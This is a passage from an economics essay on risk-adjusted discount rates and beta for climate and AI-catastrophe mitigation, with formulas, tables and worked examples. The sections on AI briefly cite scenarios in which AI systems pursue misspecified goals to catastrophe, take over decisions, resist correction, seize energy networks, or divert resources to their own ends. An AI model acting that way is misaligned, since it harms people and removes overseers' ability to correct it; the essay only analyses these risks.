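Beta can be negative even when growth is uncertain and warming and damage are not. In Zhou and van der Ploeg's model of clean and dirty sectors, it can turn negative midway through the transition.

For shocks to clean productivity, their formula simplifies if damage is proportional to output and rises with the square of warming:

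β = 1 + mx

Here m is the share of later warming that has not yet happened, and x is the percentage change in dirty output when a clean breakthrough raises total output by 1 percent. If people easily replace dirty goods with clean ones, x is negative. If half of the warming is still to come, beta is negative when dirty output falls by more than 2 percent for each 1 percent gain in total output. If only a tenth is still to come, dirty output must fall by more than 10 percent.

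Early in the transition, the clean sector is too small for its shocks to move total consumption much, so shocks to the dirty sector dominate and mitigation's beta is positive. In the middle, clean breakthroughs affect the whole economy and there is still a lot of warming to avoid, so beta is no longer positive. Late in the transition, little further warming remains, m is close to zero, and beta becomes positive again. Zhou and van der Ploeg find that the risk-adjusted rate falls and then rises, while the social cost of carbon rises and then falls as a share of GDP. A single beta for the whole century, like the 0.5 in DICE-2023, would miss this pattern.

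Uncertainty about government policy can also affect whether an asset is a hedge. *Climate Risk Pricing* (Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2025) studies the shares of clean and polluting companies. Carbon taxes are now well below most estimates of the social cost of carbon, so an unexpected increase raises welfare and hurts polluters. Polluters' shares do best if taxes stay low and the climate gets worse. This makes them a hedge, so investors accept a lower return on them. The result can reverse if governments raise taxes mainly in response to bad climate news, because high taxes then hurt polluters' shares in bad times.

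The difference in returns is less than 1 percentage point in all of their calibrations. Their model covers company profits, not the benefits of cutting emissions, so it cannot be used to determine the climate beta. But it shows that shares in companies that reduce a risk need not be insurance against that risk.

### Which uncertainty dominates

Weitzman thought economists disagreed about climate mitigation because they emphasized different futures. In the middle of the range, climate damage is modest and much smaller than the uncertainty about growth, so mitigation has its highest returns in futures where people are rich. In the worst cases, damage is severe enough to determine whether people are rich or poor, so mitigation works as insurance. He did not think anyone knew how much weight to give each kind of future.

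A small calculation shows what the weight has to be. Suppose the benefit of mitigation normally rises 1 percent for each 1 percent of extra consumption, which gives a beta of 1. Suppose there is also a chance, unrelated to growth, of a catastrophe that halves consumption and makes mitigation ten times as valuable. Beta is then zero when the variance of growth equals the catastrophe's contribution:

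variance of log consumption from growth = p(1 − p) × ln 2 × ln 10

where p is the chance of catastrophe. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of 4 percent and good and bad years are independent, the variance is 0.016 over ten years and 0.16 over a century. Beta turns negative when p is above about 1 percent at ten years and about 11 percent at a century.

Uncertainty about growth builds up over time, so a given chance of catastrophe has less effect on the sign of beta at longer horizons. If growth surprises are persistent, as some climate models assume, an even higher chance of catastrophe is needed to make beta negative over a century. The same project can therefore be insurance over the next decade but pay off more when growth is high over the next hundred years.

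## Why the expected benefits must be adjusted along with the rate

If mitigation has a positive beta, its benefits grow with the economy, so the expected benefits have to be adjusted along with the discount rate. Economists usually raise only the rate. Prest thinks this is a common mistake in cost-benefit analysis, where analysts calculate benefits in a model with a single, certain growth path and then discount them at a rate meant for uncertain benefits. He notes that the drafts of the 2023 US circulars had whole sections on adjusting the rate for risk but did not mention expected values. The only exception he knows of is a French government study, which also concentrates on the rate.

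In the earlier 35-year example, consumption either doubles or stays the same, and the average benefit of 100 is worth 40 today at the risk-adjusted rate of about 2.7 percent. A model with one growth path would put consumption in the middle, about 41 percent above today's level. With a beta of 2, the benefit on that path is 80. Discounting 80 at 2.7 percent gives 32, a fifth below the correct value of 40. An analyst who ignored growth would discount the benefit at today's consumption, which is also 40, and get 16.

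### When a higher beta raises the value

Set consumption today to 1 and let the benefit in year t be c^β. If yearly growth follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each year is independent of the last, the expected benefit grows at the rate

βμ + ½β²σ²

The first term is ordinary growth. The second appears because a run of good years adds more to the benefit than an equally bad run takes away. The discount rate meanwhile rises by βπ, or βγσ² in the standard model. The present value of the benefit therefore changes with each extra year of waiting at the rate

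βμ + ½β²σ² − r_f − βγσ²

Raising beta slightly changes this expression by μ + βσ² − γσ² per unit of beta. The value of the project rises with beta when that sum is positive, or

β > γ − μ/σ²

Dietz and colleagues derive this condition and test it with US growth of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 4 percent, so μ/σ² is 12.5. The threshold for beta is then −10.5 if γ = 2 and −2.5 if γ = 10. Few projects have a beta that low, so Dietz and colleagues conclude that the value of most investments, including emission cuts, rises with beta.

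The comparison is between projects that would have the same benefit if consumption never changed. If two projects instead have the same expected benefit, the one with the higher beta is always worth less, because only the discount rate differs. This second case applies to an economist who has already averaged the benefits of AI mitigation over many possible futures, so a higher beta only lowers their estimate of its value.

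### The same test with the market's premium

Since γσ² is the model's risk premium, the condition can also be written as

μ + βσ² > π

Dietz and colleagues do not put the observed premium into this inequality. If we do, using their market estimate of 4.8 points, growth of 2 percent and σ² of 0.16 points, a higher beta raises the value only if beta exceeds (4.8 − 2) / 0.16, or 17.5, which is higher than any plausible project's beta.

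| Risk premium (points) | Where it comes from | Value rises with beta above (2% growth) | Growth needed if beta is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Standard model, γ = 2 | −10.5 | 0.2% |
| 1.6 | Standard model, γ = 10 | −2.5 | 1.4% |
| 2.2 | Gollier's figure for a claim on GDP | 1.25 | 2.0% |
| 4.8 | US market data | 17.5 | 4.6% |

Dietz and colleagues lean towards the market premium for the discount rate, but their conclusion that the value of mitigation rises with beta depends on the much smaller premiums that the model produces. A descriptive analyst who uses a premium of 4.8 points cannot rely on that conclusion. At that premium and ordinary growth rates, a positive beta makes mitigation less valuable, even after the expected benefit is properly adjusted.

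The adjustment is still worth making. The next table shows a project that would pay 100 in 50 years if consumption stayed at today's level. The calculations use a risk-free rate of 1.6 percent, a premium of 4.8 percentage points and continuous compounding.

| Beta | Discount rate | Expected benefit | Value today | Value if the benefit stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.8% | 61 | 91 | 149 |
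| 0 | 1.6% | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 6.4% | 283 | 12 | 4 |
| 2 | 11.2% | 867 | 3 | 0.4 |

Leaving the benefit at 100 undervalues a project with a beta of 1 by a factor of almost three. Insurance with a beta of −0.5 pays less as the economy grows, so an analyst who lowers the rate without lowering the benefit overvalues it by about 60 percent. With Gollier's premium of 2.2 points, the growth of the benefit and the extra discounting nearly cancel, so a project with a beta of 1 is worth only about 6 percent less than one with a beta of zero.

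For a project with a beta of 1, the condition holds again once expected growth passes about 4.6 percent a year, and Jones assumes 10 percent growth for AI. At 10 percent growth and the same 4.8-point premium, the project with a beta of 1 is worth about 14 times as much as the one with a beta of zero over 50 years. The risk-free rate would probably be much higher in such an economy, but that would lower both values by the same proportion. It is unclear whether the premium would stay at 4.8 points, since the data behind it come from an economy that grew at 2 percent.

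The threshold of 17.5 also depends on growth following a bell curve, which cannot produce a premium of 4.8 points with any ordinary γ. The earlier example of rare disasters does produce that premium. With its numbers and growth of 2 percent in ordinary years, the threshold falls to about 2.6, which is still above most estimates of beta. For a higher beta to raise the value of a project with a beta of 1, growth in ordinary years has to exceed 4.4 percent, close to the 4.6 percent from the simpler calculation. So it still holds reasonably well that, at the market's premium, a higher beta lowers the value of mitigation unless people expect growth well above the historical rate.

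### What uncertainty does to the total

Prest asks a different question, which is whether uncertainty about growth makes emission cuts more or less valuable than they would be if growth were certain. As in his formula for the premium, σ is the standard deviation of the average growth rate and does not shrink over time. Uncertainty then multiplies the present value of a benefit in year t by

e^(½(β − γ)²σ²t²)

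The exponent is a square, so it is never negative. Uncertainty about growth therefore raises the value of mitigation whether beta is high, low or negative, and has no effect only when β = γ. In the 35-year example, beta and γ are both 2, so the model with two futures gives 40, the same as a model with one middling growth path that discounts 80 at the Ramsey rate.

In the formula, precaution lowers the risk-free rate, beta raises or lowers the rate, and uncertainty raises the expected benefit. The table gives the sizes of these three effects at 100 years, with γ = 2 and σ = 1 percentage point. A value of 1 means no change from the case without uncertainty.

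| Beta | Effect through the discount rate | Effect through the expected benefit | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 20 | 1.1 | 23 |
| 0 | 7.4 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 90 | 1.6 |

An analyst who adjusts only the discount rate would conclude that uncertainty reduces the value of a project with a beta of 2 to about a seventh, when it actually leaves the value unchanged.

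Prest's result that uncertainty never lowers the value depends on what he holds fixed. He keeps the average growth rate the same, and uncertainty then raises average consumption, because compounding helps the fast paths more than it hurts the slow ones. If average consumption is held fixed instead, the effect is proportional to

½(γ − β)(γ − β + 1)

For a beta of 1 this is ½γ(γ − 1), the same as Lemoine's sum of precaution and damage scaling. It is negative when beta is between γ and γ + 1, so with γ = 2 uncertainty would slightly reduce the value of a project with a beta of 2.5. Most estimates of the climate beta are below 2, where the two versions agree on the sign. Zhou and van der Ploeg's lower limit of 1.5 comes from a formula that includes precaution and risk but not the change in the expected benefit.

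Prest also argues that a higher beta raises the social cost of carbon at every horizon. For GIVE's longest horizon, 280 years, he calculates that this holds for any beta above −1.27. His formula includes the logarithm of today's consumption, which he enters as $18,000, so the threshold depends on the unit of money. In thousands of dollars, it would be about 0.1. Dietz and colleagues leave this term out, and without it Prest's numbers give a threshold of about 0.7 at 280 years and −0.3 at 100 years. GIVE's average beta of 0.87 is above all of these, so his conclusion still holds for that model, but by a much smaller margin than −1.27 suggests.

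### Whether surprises in growth last

Nordhaus disagreed with this line of work in a 2023 comment on the US Environmental Protection Agency's discount rates. As Prest quotes him, the largest risk premium possible in GIVE is 0.2 percent a year, so the discount rate would be "virtually identical" to the risk-free rate for any beta between 0 and 1. Prest calculates the premium directly from GIVE's simulations and finds that it averages about 1.3 percentage points over the model's 280 years and reaches 2.7 points by 2300.

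The gap comes from how long surprises in growth last. If each year's growth is independent of other years', a standard deviation of 1 percent for one year's growth becomes 0.1 percent for average growth over a century. The premium is then βγσ² at every horizon. With GIVE's γ of 1.24 and the historical standard deviation of 4 percent, a beta of 1 gives a premium of almost exactly Nordhaus's 0.2 points.

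GIVE uses growth projections that Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) built partly from a survey of experts. Uncertainty about average growth persists in these projections, so GIVE's premium follows the earlier formula βγσ²t. At 280 years, the average growth rate has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, which gives a premium of about 2 points with a beta of 0.9. The simulated premium is higher, at 2.7 points, probably because the projections allow more very fast growth after 2100 than a bell curve does.

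Persistent uncertainty also changes how the discount rate moves over time. The full risk-adjusted rate is

r = δ + γμ − ½γ²σ²t + βγσ²t

Precaution lowers the rate more at longer horizons, and the risk premium raises it more. The rate rises with the horizon when β is above γ/2. In GIVE, β is about 0.9 and γ/2 is 0.62, so the rate rises. With the γ of 2 that many economists prefer, the same β would make the rate fall slightly. If growth surprises don't last, neither effect changes with the horizon, so the rate is flat.

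Prest finds it hard to believe that people could be more certain about average growth over three centuries than over one year, and he cites both econometric work and the survey against this idea. Nordhaus seems to accept part of this argument in his own model. The published version of DICE-2023, in Barrage and Nordhaus's *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (2024), assumes that average growth has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point over a period of any length, and therefore lowers the discount rate for distant years. But it keeps the risk premium at 2.5 points at every horizon.

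DICE-2023 therefore makes both adjustments that Lemoine (2023) calls critical, for precaution and for beta, but not Prest's third, because it calculates damage on a single growth path. Adding the third would have little effect. With a beta of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 point in the growth rate, uncertainty raises the expected benefit a century away by about 13 percent, while the 2.5-point premium divides its present value by 12. Prest's claim that the effect on expected benefits outweighs the effect on the rate holds when the same growth model produces both, but not when the premium comes from the stock market and the expected benefit from a bell curve for growth.

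Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that estimates of the climate beta have a "thin empirical basis" and that a deterministic model cannot fully capture these uncertainties. Their discount rate assumes a beta of 0.5, but the benefits in their newer version of DICE probably grow faster than that implies. Damage in DICE is proportional to output, and Dietz and colleagues found that the 2013 version implied a beta near 1.

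The discount rate has a large effect on the estimated social cost of carbon. DICE-2023 estimates it at $66 a ton under current policies, using a discount rate that starts at 4.5 percent and then declines. At a constant 2 percent, the same model gives $176, close to GIVE's $185.

### Calculating both adjustments together

An economist can avoid the mismatch by simulating many futures, each with its own growth path, benefit and discount factor, and averaging the discounted benefits. This average includes both effects of beta, so it doesn't need a separate risk-adjusted rate. GIVE works this way, and so does *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), which gives each simulated future its own discount rate that varies with growth. Prest reports that when Rennert and colleagues broke the link between growth and the discount rate, their estimates of the social cost of carbon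 could be wrong by up to a factor of nine.

The equity premium puzzle remains unsolved. In *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, Newell, Pizer and Prest choose δ and γ to match interest rates and growth forecasts together. Prest sees no way to match both safe and risky rates without giving up the standard model. A descriptive analyst who wants to match the market's equity premium could simulate futures that include disasters large enough to explain it, but would then have to specify what mitigation is worth in each disaster.

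For AI, the uncertainty about growth is mostly lasting. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the economy grows at 2 percent for the next 30 years and a 10 percent chance that AI raises growth to 10 percent. Suppose also that mitigation would be worth 100 at today's consumption, beta is 1, γ is 2 and δ is zero.

The benefit is 182 in the slow future and about 2,009 in the fast one, so the expected benefit is 365. Its correct value today is about 50, which corresponds to a risk-adjusted rate of 6.6 percent. An analyst who discounted only the benefit in the slow future, the most likely one, at 6.6 percent would get 25, half the correct value. The fast future supplies 55 percent of the expected benefit but only 1 percent of the value today, because people in it would be 20 times richer than today and would gain very little from an extra dollar. In this model, whether AI growth is 10 percent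 or 20 percent makes little difference to the value today, as long as the benefit of mitigation rises no faster than consumption.

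## The beta of an AI catastrophe that people survive

With a beta of 1, very fast growth adds little to the value of mitigation today. The growth channel could make the beta of AI mitigation higher than 1, and the damage channel could make it negative.

*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* (Pindyck and Martin, 2017) separates catastrophes that destroy consumption from those that cause death. Beta is easiest to work out when a catastrophe only destroys consumption, because economists can reuse the method they developed for climate damage.

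### When danger grows with capability

Suppose the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes. Let A stand for that capability. Consumption is proportional to A, the chance of a catastrophe is proportional to A^k, and a catastrophe destroys a share L of consumption. The expected loss is the chance times the loss, so it is proportional to

A^k × L × A = L × A^(1 + k)

Suppose an evaluation program catches one in ten dangerous AI systems before release, and so prevents one catastrophe in ten. If k is 1, doubling capability doubles both the chance of a catastrophe and the consumption at stake. The program's benefit then quadruples while consumption doubles, which gives a beta of 2. For any mitigation that cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fixed proportion, the growth channel gives a beta of about 1 + k.

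Other mitigation removes a fixed amount of risk. Keeping AI out of the control room of one power grid might lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, whether from 2 to 1 percent or from 10 to 9 percent. If capability doubles, only the consumption at stake doubles, so beta is about 1. Climate economists' simple model gives a similar range, with a beta between 1 and 2 when damage rises with the square of warming.

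The formula 1 + k assumes that consumption rises in proportion to AI capability and depends on nothing else. If consumption rises only 0.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in capability, beta is 1 + 2k, because a given rise in consumption then comes with a larger rise in danger. If AI accounts for only half of the uncertainty about future consumption, beta is 1 + k/2, because many futures are then rich for reasons unrelated to AI.

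Nobody has measured k, but there are theoretical reasons to think it is positive. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study AI systems that pursue a fixed goal, defined by outcomes, that doesn't capture everything people want. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe, and that limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This suggests that the danger may rise sharply past some level of capability, which a smooth curve like A^k would not show.

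In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner expect explosive growth only if AI takes over the main economic and political decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. They also assume that AI poses no existential risk without such a takeover. In one of their illustrations, each step towards disaster has a 50 percent chance, so AI takes over in a quarter of all futures, and three-quarters of those takeovers end in extinction or permanent disempowerment. The probabilities are invented, and some of these outcomes are not survivable, but any model in which explosive growth and existential risk both require a takeover will have a strong growth channel.

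### When alignment is harder than expected

Alignment means making an AI system's goals compatible with people's long-run wellbeing. Suppose economists know how fast the economy will grow, but alignment turns out to be harder than researchers thought. Catastrophe is then more likely at every level of capability, so a program that prevents one in ten catastrophes prevents more of them. People are also poorer on average, so the damage channel makes beta negative.

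There is plenty of uncertainty of this kind. Growiec and Prettner give six reasons to expect alignment to be hard, including that a very capable system can have almost any goal, that developers can specify only rough proxies for what people want, and that a system that has taken control may not let anyone correct a mistake. But they write that nobody yet knows whether alignment is achievable.

The strength of the damage channel depends on L. With γ = 2, the wellbeing from consumption c is −1/c, apart from a constant. Losing a share L of consumption C therefore lowers wellbeing by

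1/((1 − L)C) − 1/C = L / ((1 − L)C)

If an extra dollar were worth as much after the disaster as before it, the loss would be L/C. The true loss is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − L), which is 1.05 when L is 5 percent, 1.43 when L is 30 percent and 2 when L is 50 percent, so mitigation has little insurance value against small disasters.

Published scenarios cover a wide range of losses. In one scenario in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), AI systems seize control of energy networks, leaving 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States unmet for three months. That would be a severe emergency, but the lasting loss of consumption might be small. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) assumes a much larger loss from a sudden leap in AI. Total consumption rises by 50 percent, but a typical household keeps only half its previous share, so its own consumption falls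 by 25 percent.

In that scenario, the sign of beta depends on whose consumption the economist uses. Mitigation that prevents the leap pays off in a future where total consumption is high but the typical household is poor. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related problem, in which AI agents use up resources for their own purposes and leave less for people. Measured GDP can still boom, because the agents' activity counts as output. If GDP doubled and agents absorbed 60 percent of it, people would have 20 percent less than before. An economist who estimated beta from GDP would treat this future as rich and could get the sign wrong.

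### When richer societies buy more safety

The wealth channel lowers beta by weakening the link between growth and danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe safety as a luxury, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. In their model, technology A sets the most that people could consume. Society chooses to consume a share x of that amount and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by leaving risky technology unused. The yearly chance of an existential catastrophe is proportional to

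A^a × x^b

Both exponents are positive, so better technology raises the danger and sacrifices lower it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that b is larger than a, so a society can reduce the danger by spending all its extra income on safety.

While people are poor, an extra dollar of consumption is worth more to them than the safety it could buy, so they give up none and the danger rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, they start to give up consumption for safety. Under the best policy, the wellbeing lost by giving up another 1 percent of consumption equals the value of the safety gained. The loss is proportional to C^(1 − γ), and the gain is proportional to the yearly danger times the value of the future. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, so the value of the future eventually stops growing, and the danger then has to fall in proportion to C^(1 − γ). With γ = 2,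 the danger halves each time consumption doubles.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this path with γ = 1.5, starting in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set the other parameters so that the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is about 0.1 percent today and peaks around 2050. In this simulation, humanity's chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever, from today on, is about 65 percent.

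If the chance of a survivable catastrophe followed the same path, the beta of proportional mitigation would be 2 before the peak, because both the danger and the consumption at stake rise in proportion to technology. Long after the peak, it would be 2 − γ, which is 0.5 in the simulation, zero if γ = 2, and −1 if γ = 3.

But getting richer gives people less reason to buy extra safety against a survivable catastrophe than against a fatal one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that the share of consumption people would give up to avoid losing a fixed share of it does not depend on how rich they are. With γ = 2, people facing a 10 percent chance of losing 30 percent of their consumption would give up about 4 percent to remove the risk, whether they consume 1.5 or 6. In this framework, richer people spend a larger share on safety because staying alive is worth more to them. That extra spending would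 reduce survivable risks mainly if the same precautions worked against both kinds of catastrophe, which seems plausible for monitoring and access controls but less so for protecting jobs or power grids.

The model also assumes that a planner chooses the best policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that policy failures could weaken or reverse the effect. A comment in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, objects that countries may build dangerous technology out of fear of being conquered, however rich they are. Competition between AI companies could have a similar effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add in a newer version of their paper (2025) that technological progress can reduce danger directly by bringing technical solutions sooner. If AI research produces better safety tools along with more capable systems, k could be low even if rich societies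 spend no more on safety.

### A worked example with two growth paths

Suppose consumption is 1 today, γ is 2 and δ is zero. Consumption has a 70 percent chance of growing to 1.5 in 20 years, or about 2 percent a year, and a 30 percent chance of growing to 6, or about 9 percent a year. A catastrophe would destroy 30 percent of consumption in year 20. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent if growth is slow and 10 percent if it is fast. Mitigation prevents one catastrophe in ten.

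The expected benefit in each future is the chance of catastrophe, times the tenth that mitigation prevents, times the consumption saved:

Slow growth: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.00045

Fast growth: 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 6 = 0.018

Weighted by the chances of slow and fast growth, the expected benefit is 0.7 × 0.00045 + 0.3 × 0.018, or about 0.0057.

To find its value today, replace the consumption saved with the wellbeing saved. Avoiding a 30 percent loss adds 0.3 / (0.7C), or about 0.429/C, to wellbeing. Because consumption today is 1, one unit of wellbeing is worth one unit of today's consumption:

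Slow growth: 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.429 / 1.5 = 0.00029

Fast growth: 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.429 / 6 = 0.00071

The weighted average is about 0.00041. For someone who consumes $50,000 a year, mitigation would be worth about $21 today. With continuous compounding, the rate that turns 0.0057 into 0.00041 over 20 years is 13.1 percent.

The risk-free rate in this economy comes from today's value of one certain unit of consumption in year 20, which is the average marginal utility across all four outcomes. Marginal utility averages 0.449 with slow growth and 0.031 with fast growth, including the chance of catastrophe in each case. The probability-weighted average of the two is 0.324, which implies a risk-free rate of 5.6 percent. The table compares these results with the case in which slow growth is certain.

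| | Slow growth only | Slow or fast growth |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit in year 20 | 0.00045 | 0.0057 |
| Value today | 0.00029 | 0.00041 |
| Implied discount rate | 2.3% | 13.1% |
| Risk-free rate in the model | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| Value if discounted at 1% | 0.00037 | 0.0047 |
| Value if discounted at 7% | 0.00011 | 0.0014 |

If slow growth is the only possibility, only the catastrophe can change consumption, so only the damage channel operates. Mitigation is then insurance, and its discount rate is 1.7 points below the risk-free rate. Adding a 30 percent chance of fast growth, while keeping the catastrophe just as damaging, raises the discount rate to 7.5 points above the risk-free rate, so beta changes from negative to positive.

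Neither market rate gives the right value. With only slow growth, discounting at 1 percent overvalues mitigation by about 29 percent, while discounting at 7 percent gives less than half the correct value. With both growth paths, 7 percent gives more than three times the correct value and 1 percent gives about 11 times. Even a completely safe benefit would need a discount rate of 4 percent or more in this example, because the standard model gives a higher risk-free rate than the market does.

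Mitigation is worth about 45 percent more in the case with the higher discount rate, because the possibility of fast growth makes the expected benefit nearly 13 times as large, which outweighs the heavier discounting. Raising the rate to 13.1 percent but leaving the benefit at 0.00045, the mistake Prest describes, would give a value of about 0.00003, less than a tenth of the correct one.

### How steeply the danger has to rise

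The tenfold difference in danger between the two growth paths is an assumption. We can check it against two models of extinction risk, if the chance of a survivable catastrophe behaves the same way. In the simple version of Jones's model, each 1 percent of growth brings the same danger however fast it comes. The danger over 20 years then depends on the logarithm of consumption, and fast growth is about 4.4 times as dangerous as slow growth. If the yearly danger is instead proportional to technology, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model before people make any sacrifices, fast growth is about 2.3 times as dangerous.

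The next table keeps the chance of catastrophe with slow growth at 1 percent and changes only the chance with fast growth. The risk-free rate is about 5.6 or 5.7 percent in every row.

| Chance of catastrophe with fast growth | Assumption | Expected benefit | Value today | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | Wealth channel, danger halves when consumption doubles | 0.00045 | 0.00021 | 3.9% |
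| 1% | Growth has no effect on danger | 0.00086 | 0.00022 | 6.8% |
| 2.3% | Yearly danger proportional to technology | 0.0015 | 0.00025 | 9.1% |
| 4.4% | Same danger for each 1 percent of growth | 0.0027 | 0.00029 | 11.1% |
| 10% | Original example | 0.0057 | 0.00041 | 13.1% |

Beta is positive in every row but the first. Even when growth has no effect on the danger, the discount rate is above the risk-free rate because a catastrophe destroys more consumption in a richer world. Beta turns negative only if fast growth is less than about two-thirds as dangerous as slow growth, which would require a strong wealth channel or much better safety technology.

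The finding that mitigation is worth more when fast growth is possible depends more on the assumptions. With slow growth only, the value was 0.00029, which is higher than in the first three rows and almost the same as in the fourth. The value of proportional mitigation in a given future is proportional to C^(1 + k − γ), so it is higher in richer futures only if k is above γ − 1. This means that when consumption quadruples, the danger has to more than quadruple if γ = 2 and rise more than sixteenfold if γ = 3. With γ = 3, even in the original example, mitigation would be worth less when fast growth is possible.

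### Which channel dominates

The balance between the growth and damage channels depends on the size of the loss, the uncertainty about growth and the time until the benefit arrives. If the chance of catastrophe is small, γ is 2 and growth follows a bell curve, the discount rate for proportional mitigation differs from the risk-free rate by

[2(1 + k)V − ln(1/(1 − L))] / t

Here V is the variance of log consumption in year t. The first term is the growth channel, and the second is the damage channel. The damage term is a one-time adjustment, so it affects the yearly rate less when the benefit is further away. The growth term matters more for distant benefits if people are unsure about the average growth rate.

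The table shows the result in percentage points for k = 1 and L = 30 percent. A negative number means mitigation works as insurance. The last two columns add uncertainty about average growth to the historical 4 percent volatility of yearly growth. In the two-path example, the standard deviation of average growth is about 3 percentage points.

| Years until the benefit | Yearly volatility only | Average growth uncertain by 1 point | Average growth uncertain by 3 points |
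|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6.5 | −6.3 | −4.7 |
| 10 | −2.9 | −2.5 | +0.7 |
| 20 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +6.1 |
| 40 | −0.3 | +1.3 | +14.1 |

For a catastrophe in the next few years, the damage channel dominates even if people are very unsure how AI will affect growth, because differences in growth have little time to make some futures much richer than others. After about a decade, the growth channel can dominate, but only if people think AI might change the growth rate by several percentage points. An economist who expects AI to affect growth modestly should treat mitigation as insurance for 20 years or more.

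A larger loss extends the period in which mitigation is insurance. If the catastrophe destroyed half of consumption, the ten-year difference in the last column would be −2.7 points instead of +0.7. A larger risk premium shortens the period. With Gollier's market premium of 2.2 points instead of the model's, a growth-channel beta of 2 adds 4.4 points to the rate at every horizon. For a 30 percent loss, this addition exceeds the damage term after about eight years.

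### Why a single beta fits a rare disaster badly

Dietz and colleagues' method for the climate beta compares the logarithms of benefit and consumption. It does not work for an all-or-nothing disaster, because mitigation has no benefit unless it prevents a catastrophe, and zero has no logarithm. In the slow-growth future of the two-path example, mitigation saves 0.45 units of consumption in one case out of a thousand and nothing in the other 999.

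An economist can avoid the zeros by averaging over the chance of catastrophe within each growth path. The average benefit is 0.00045 with slow growth and 0.018 with fast growth, so it rises fortyfold when consumption quadruples. This gives a beta of about 2.7, which equals 1 + k when the danger rises tenfold. But averaging leaves out the damage channel, because it does not show that each payoff replaces consumption a disaster would have destroyed.

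The premium on a claim to all consumption in this example is about 2.8 points, so the standard formula with a beta of 2.7 gives a discount rate of about 13.0 percent. This is close to the correct 13.1 percent only by luck. Without the damage channel, the correct rate would be 14.9 percent. The formula gives a lower rate than that because it assumes a bell curve for growth, while the example has two widely separated paths. This error happens to be about as large as the effect of the damage.

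If only slow growth is possible, a rare disaster makes the whole economy barely riskier, so the premium on a claim to all consumption is about 0.015 percentage points. Beta would have to be about −110 to put the discount rate 1.7 points below the risk-free rate. Like the climate beta of −19, this beta can't be meaningfully combined with a market premium.

The climate beta is not strictly constant either. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that it varies with economic growth in their simple model, so r_f + βπ is only an approximation. They could still use one beta for each date because the relationship between the two logarithms was nearly linear in the DICE simulations. It cannot be nearly linear for a disaster that either happens or does not.

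Using beta to set a discount rate also assumes that the project is too small to affect the economy as a whole. Mitigation that prevented most AI catastrophes would raise average consumption and make the future less risky, which would change the discount rate. The same problem arises when society faces several possible catastrophes. Pindyck and Martin explain that whether one is worth averting depends on what people do about the others.

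A single beta for AI mitigation would also hide a difference between preventing a catastrophe and limiting its harm. Backup power systems and food reserves give survivors more to consume without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose such measures restore a tenth of the lost consumption in every catastrophe in the two-path example. Their expected benefit is 0.0057, the same as for prevention, but their value today is about 0.00057 instead of 0.00041, because the benefit goes entirely to people who have just lost 30 percent of their consumption. Prevention saves the whole loss, including the part that matters less to them. The discount rate is therefore 11.5 percent for limiting harm and 13.1 percent for prevention. With slow growth only, the rates are 0.7 and 2.3 percent.

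## What changes when the catastrophe is extinction

Mitigation against a survivable catastrophe saves consumption, so economists can value it by how much wellbeing people would lose without that consumption. With γ = 2 and an initial consumption of 1, the earlier formula, L / (1 − L), gives a loss of wellbeing of 9 when consumption falls by 90 percent, 99 when it falls by 99 percent, and infinity when it falls to zero. An economist who treated extinction as a fall in consumption to zero would have to conclude that society should pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of it.

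That conclusion rests on a poor description of extinction. The formula assumes that people who consume nothing place infinite value on additional goods, but after an extinction nobody is alive to want any. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, writes in his preface to *Hedging the Singularity* that consumption in extinction is better modeled as undefined than as zero. AI agents generated the rest of that paper, and its model does set consumption to zero. But its asset prices exclude futures that end in extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the payoff.

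### Where the beta method breaks down

After an extinction neither consumption nor marginal utility exists, so market prices contain little information about it.

In the example with two growth paths, catastrophe risk changes the risk-free rate only slightly. The rate is 5.71 percent if there is no chance of catastrophe. A survivable catastrophe with an average chance of 3.7 percent lowers it to 5.64 percent, because people want savings in case it happens. If the catastrophe is extinction instead, the rate rises to 5.77 percent, because a bond is worthless to a saver who is not alive to collect. Ordinary changes in interest rates would hide effects this small.

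When a program prevents extinction, its benefit also comes in a world that goes on as usual, with consumption of 1.5 or 6 in the example. Nobody in that world is poor because of the catastrophe, so the damage channel disappears. People gain years of life, whose value depends on consumption differently from the value of goods.

Averting a catastrophe is also too large a project for the standard method. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) give an example with two catastrophes that would each halve consumption at a future date. With γ = 2 and no discounting, people would give up 33 percent of their consumption to avert one catastrophe if it were the only threat. If both threatened, they would give up 40 percent to avert one and 60 percent to avert both. If averting each costs 35 percent, each project passes a cost-benefit test when considered separately, but people do best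 by averting only one.

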